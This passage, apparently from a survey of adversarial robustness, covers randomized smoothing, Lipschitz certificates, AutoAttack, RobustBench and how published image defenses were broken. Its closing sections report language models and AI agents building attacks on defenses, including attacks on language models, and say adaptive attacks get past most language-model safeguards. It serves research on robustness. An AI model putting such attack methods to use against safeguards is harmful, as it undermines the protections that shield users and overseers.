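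The comparison with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model may also have a better architecture or more training data. Matching architectures is fairer, but Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models he could match. The ordinary models' accuracies also came from different publications with different training methods, and none of the robust models was newer than 2024.

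The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed on ImageNet. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, about 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.4%, and the gap was under 14 points. Since the dataset and the budget stayed the same, a large part of the earlier gap must have come from the models and training methods. Bunzel's figures cannot show how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable.

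### Randomized smoothing

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated radius can alter the model's answer. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a proof. Until 2019, most certified defenses worked only for small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this restriction because it treats the network as a black box. Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then derived the largest radius that the method can guarantee.

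The method starts with any classifier f and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often for such noisy copies. If f chooses the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer cannot change within the L2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 would increase the radius to 1.16.

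The proof for two classes, A and B, looks for the base classifier that an attacker would like best:

1. Take an image x and a change δ. The only known fact about f is that it assigns 90% of the noisy copies of x to class A. Many different classifiers fit this description.
2. Among them, find the one that assigns the fewest noisy copies of x + δ to class A. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this is a linear classifier. Its boundary is at right angles to δ, with class B on the far side.
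3. In the direction of δ, the noise is a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For 90% of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary must be 1.28σ, or 0.64, away from x.
4. Moving the image towards the boundary reduces A's share of the votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). A change of length 0.3 leaves A with 75%, and one of length 0.64 leaves it with exactly half.

If the worst classifier that fits the description still gives A a majority, so does every other classifier that fits it. Since f could be that worst classifier, which is linear, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

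Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network either, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to count how often f chose it. From this count they calculated a lower limit for p_A that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the limit was above one half, they used it in the formula to calculate the radius. Otherwise, the procedure gave no answer.

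On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, this gave a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%, measured on 500 test images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images.

### The limits of smoothing

The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. With σ = 1.00, they certified 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eased this tradeoff by choosing σ separately for each image. An attacker might try to change the chosen σ, so the method also smooths and certifies the model that selects it. The final radius is the smaller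 of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6% to 20.0% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. Predictions took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the lower limit for p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Reaching 4σ would take more than 200,000 copies, and for σ = 0.25 that would extend the radius only from 0.95 to 1.0. The guarantee is also probabilistic, with up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

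The guarantee covers L2 changes, whereas most work on adversarial training uses L∞. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits L2 changes of up to about 1.74, so an L2 certificate would need that radius to cover them all. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image, a budget of 4/255 permits L2 changes of up to about 6.1, twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' main results.

### Deterministic certificates

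Other methods give certificates with no chance of error from sampling. In principle, a program can determine exactly whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, but the time this takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Bound propagation is quicker because it overestimates the range of values each unit can take, working layer by layer from the range allowed for each pixel. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

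The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always 0, but simple bound propagation treats them as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so the method may fail to certify a robust network.

Lipschitz networks make the calculation easier by design. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For L2 changes, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

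R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

If L is 1 and the top score leads the next by 0.7, the radius is about 0.49. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit for L. In ordinary networks this product is usually so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Designers therefore restrict each layer to a constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which leave distances unchanged. They also train the network to produce large leads, because small leads would give certified radii that are correct but close to zero. A large lead is no evidence of robustness if the constant is unknown. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 was enough to reverse the decision. A Lipschitz network had a certified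 radius of 0.24 for the same image.

The proof works only if the constraint holds everywhere. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalized violations only at randomly sampled points near the training images. Their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.20, but this robust accuracy was measured rather than certified.

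### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Recent smoothing methods remove most of the noise before classifying the image. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The guarantee still holds because the proof assumes nothing about f, so the denoiser can count as part of it. But the denoiser sometimes restores the wrong details, which can mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that caused especially harmful errors of this kind and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

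In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. Their training method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal without computationally heavy corrections at every step. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighboring pixels, with shifts that move values between positions and so preserve distances exactly. All radii in the table are L2.

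| Method | Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
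| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |

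Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, although Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their percentages could be off by about nine points either way. On CIFAR-10 the comparison is closer. The Lipschitz network certifies fewer images at 0.42 than smoothing does at 0.5, but its clean accuracy is 17.5 points higher. Hu and colleagues trained this network with additional images from a diffusion model. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy, so each extra image helps less as the set grows.

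A proof about a network's mathematics does not guarantee that the program that issues the certificates is correct. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the published code of one Lipschitz method that let a model be certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large.

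Rounding errors can also make certificates false, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates even from a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic, because the network itself still rounded its results. An attacker who controls the network's weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray proposes calculating how far rounding could shift the network's outputs anywhere within the radius, and allowing for that shift before issuing a certificate.

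## Standard tests, leaderboards and the robustness reached by 2026

Most defenses published after 2018 came without a proof, so their claims still depended on how well their authors had attacked them. These tests had improved between 2017, when hardly any authors tried an adaptive attack on their own defense, and 2020, when nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the defenses had improved as well.

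### Thirteen more broken defenses

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. The attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, and most of the defended models were no more robust than a baseline model.

This took no new techniques. The defenses' original authors had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without changing it to suit the new one. Their attacks were also more complicated than necessary, while Tramèr and colleagues' were all simpler and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent.

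Much of the work was in choosing what to maximize. Some of the original attacks used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Against defenses that try to detect adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues often chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until it produced the same values in an inner layer of the network as that image did. A detector that uses only those values cannot distinguish the two.

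Many of the papers also claimed that adding adversarial training made their defense stronger. But several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had happened with thermometer encoding, because the attack used in training was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses, and that adaptive attacks always need a person to tune them.

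The tuning can be quick. For *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Carlini recorded his keystrokes while he partly broke a defense that plants decoy weaknesses in a network to trap attackers. He took two and a half hours from first opening the code, and he called that time typical.

### AutoAttack

Few defenses receive this much attention from an outside expert, but a standard test can at least catch the worst overestimates. Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

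1. **APGD with the ordinary loss.** PGD normally keeps one step size throughout, and its success depends heavily on the choice. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
2. **APGD with the DLR loss.** This is the same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
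3. **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine wrong classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. In its untargeted form, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. With the ordinary loss, the same multiplication would make the gradient round to zero, which is how defensive distillation had stopped attacks.

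An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack at ε of about 8/255, and shows why the attacks need to differ. The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump. The neural level sets method controls where the boundaries between classes lie, and feature scattering is a variant of adversarial training.

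| Network | Clean | APGD, ordinary loss | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% | 60.6% |

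FAB failed on every image against k-winners-take-all, and the gradient-free attack did best. APGD with the ordinary loss achieved almost nothing against neural level sets because the logits were so large that nearly the whole gradient vanished.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the result from an attack that required much more computation. They also tested nine randomized models, averaging each gradient over 20 runs, and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine. They recommended that authors use AutoAttack as a minimum test and add attacks of their own.

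### RobustBench

AutoAttack soon became the basis of a public leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with budgets of 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm, and on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The organizers run the attacks themselves. Separate rankings cover common image corruptions, which involve no attacker.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defense:

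- Models whose gradient is zero, for example because they round their inputs. Attackers can use BPDA, but they have to find a suitable approximation for each defense.
- Models that behave randomly. Their gradients are noisy, and the same image can receive different answers, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that solve an optimization problem for every image they classify, as Defense-GAN does. Calculating a gradient through such a search is very difficult or very slow.

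Most defenses of these kinds make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The exclusions could also keep out a good defense, a bias Croce and colleagues accepted to keep the scores reliable. One excluded method is purification with diffusion models, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the RobustBench leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. The k-winners-take-all network is listed at 7.40% in this column, after 30restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD. Another entry, an adversarially trained network with an added component meant to damp small disturbances, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when the evaluation included adversarial examples made for the original network, which scores 66.56% without the added component.

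### From 44% to 74%

This table shows the highest robust accuracy over time on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, as RobustBench listed it in April 2026. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design. The first number in each network's name is its depth and the second is its width.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | 34-10 | None |
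| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 28-10 | Photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 70-16 | Photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 70-16 | Photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

No entry from 2022 beat the 2021 record. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the gains in robustness did not come from giving up more clean accuracy.

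In the paper behind the 2020 record, extra data contributed more than a larger network. A smaller 28-10 network trained with the additional photographs reached 62.76%, 3.1 points below the much larger record network. The large network reached only 57.14% without the photographs, 8.7 points lower than with them.

Synthetic images later replaced the photographs. In 2021, a 70-16 network trained with 100 million of them reached 66.10%, and images from better diffusion models then raised the record by several points. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gives 63.96% for a 28-10 network trained with one million synthetic images and 67.31% for the same network with 20 million. Training with 20 million images also ran three times as long, but doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 points.

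In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that synthetic data helped vision transformers even more. These networks divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. A transformer trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, and training with nine synthetic images for every real one raised this to 73.8%. Their largest transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images.

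That is higher than any entry in the table, but RobustBench had not listed the model by April 2026, so the figure comes only from Wu and colleagues' own test. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 network first on CIFAR-10, and in October Brau and colleagues called that network the state of the art.

### Scaling laws and human performance

The 2024 network came from a study of how far this approach can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to the formula

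L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and better images lower both B and E.

If the synthetic images are good, the best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, an earlier record network with 267 million parameters was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

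Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The fitted curves level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The exact number is unreliable because it extends the curves about a billionfold beyond the largest training run. It also assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, relying on scale alone would be impractical.

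The 90% ceiling raised the possibility that some attacked images no longer show their original class. To check, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four participants could recognize the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class.

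The usual budget of 8/255 is supposed to be small enough to leave the true class unchanged, so these images are a flaw in the benchmark. They explain only part of the gap, since removing them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, still below the human average of 96.46%. The human figures are uncertain because there were only three participants, all of them authors or colleagues. The attack targeted the network, and images designed to fool people might have lowered the human score further.

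### Hidden gradients return

In June 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported raising the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining. The method adds a step before each activation function, the part of a layer that makes it nonlinear. If a value is close to its average over the training set, the step replaces it with that average. For example, with an average of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.02, everything from 0.18 to 0.22 becomes 0.20. Amini and colleagues expected this to block small adversarial changes while keeping most useful information.

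The step is flat around the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues had noticed this, because it prevented them from training a network with the step already in place. They still measured robustness with AutoAttack, which follows gradients in three of its four attacks. RobustBench applied APGD with BPDA and lowered the accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar attack listed by RobustBench lowered it from 44.78% to 42.25%. Both results are slightly below those of the original networks, so the reported gains have disappeared. This does not prove that MeanSparse does harm, because stronger attacks might lower the original networks' scores as well. In July 2026, Bunzel still gave 75.28% as the best result on CIFAR-10.

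Defenses that clean up the image first have similar problems. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several that compress and then reconstruct each image. One did well against attacks that followed its true gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and under BPDA with a trained substitute for the compressor. Two others, designed to make the reconstructed images look realistic, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. But at a budget of 16/255, BPDA sometimes worked better than the true gradients against one of these two, which suggests that that defense's gradients become less useful to an attacker making larger changes.

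### Can language models do the attacker's work?

Checking a defense properly still takes an expert, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could do it unaided. They searched 612,495 papers for defenses with public code and narrowed the set to 211. They could not get most of the programs to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, where the code had been rewritten to be easy to analyze.

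The language model receives the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images so that the defense misclassifies them. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what the defense achieves on unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues guided the models through four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD.

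Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defenses (75%) but only about 13% of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer course defenses (13) but more real ones (11 of 51, or about 22%). It ran only 31 of the real defenses correctly and made 22 of them differentiable. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. Even including the published attack on a defense in the prompt hardly helped.

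Many of these failures were therefore ordinary programming failures, and the results date from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what AI agents can do at the end of 2026. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Those agents were improving attacks against a fixed benchmark, which is easier to automate than finding the weak point of an unfamiliar defense. But the result makes Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks look less certain than it did in 2020.

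### Why progress has been slow

A defense has to withstand every permitted change to an image, so an attacker needs to find only one that fools the network. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one image. This huge number of versions explains why robustness is hard to prove and why failed attacks prove little, but it doesn't explain why people recognize most of the attacked images that fool the best network.

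Weak testing certainly wasted effort. One 2019 defense claimed 66.9% robust accuracy, more than any network had actually achieved by then, but AutoAttack cut that to 26.9%, so anyone who built on the defense was starting from a false result. But poor evaluation cannot be the main reason the record has risen by only about eight points since 2020, because the leaderboard has corrected most such errors near the top in that time.

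The computation needed for training accounts for more of it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and most of the recent gains came from enormous synthetic datasets of images only 32 pixels square. Wu and colleagues show that a different architecture can still help, although their best model also needed five times as many passes through the data as their standard one.

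Even a model that took a lot of computation to train is robust mainly to the kinds of changes it was trained on. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this poor transfer between kinds of attack among the main limitations of adversarial training, along with the computation it requires. A model can therefore score well on a leaderboard for one norm and still have serious weaknesses under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) addresses this with software that first checks for signs of hidden gradients and then attacks a model under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes).

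Attacks outside the L∞ norm are also still improving. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presented an attack that alters only a few pixels. In one set of six ImageNet examples, it fooled a network every time by changing at most 50 of each image's 50,176 pixels, while two earlier attacks failed on all six. These examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that the earlier attacks could make a model look more robust than it was.

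### From images to language models

Language models are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes adversarial examples as an unsolved problem and cites evidence that adaptive attacks get past most existing safeguards on language models.

Progress is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers. An image benchmark sets a limit on how much each pixel may change, such as 8/255, and gives every picture a correct label, though Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of images whose labels no longer fitted after the attack. Text has no natural equivalent of that limit, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. People may also disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful, so two tests of the same safeguard can give different success rates without either being wrong.
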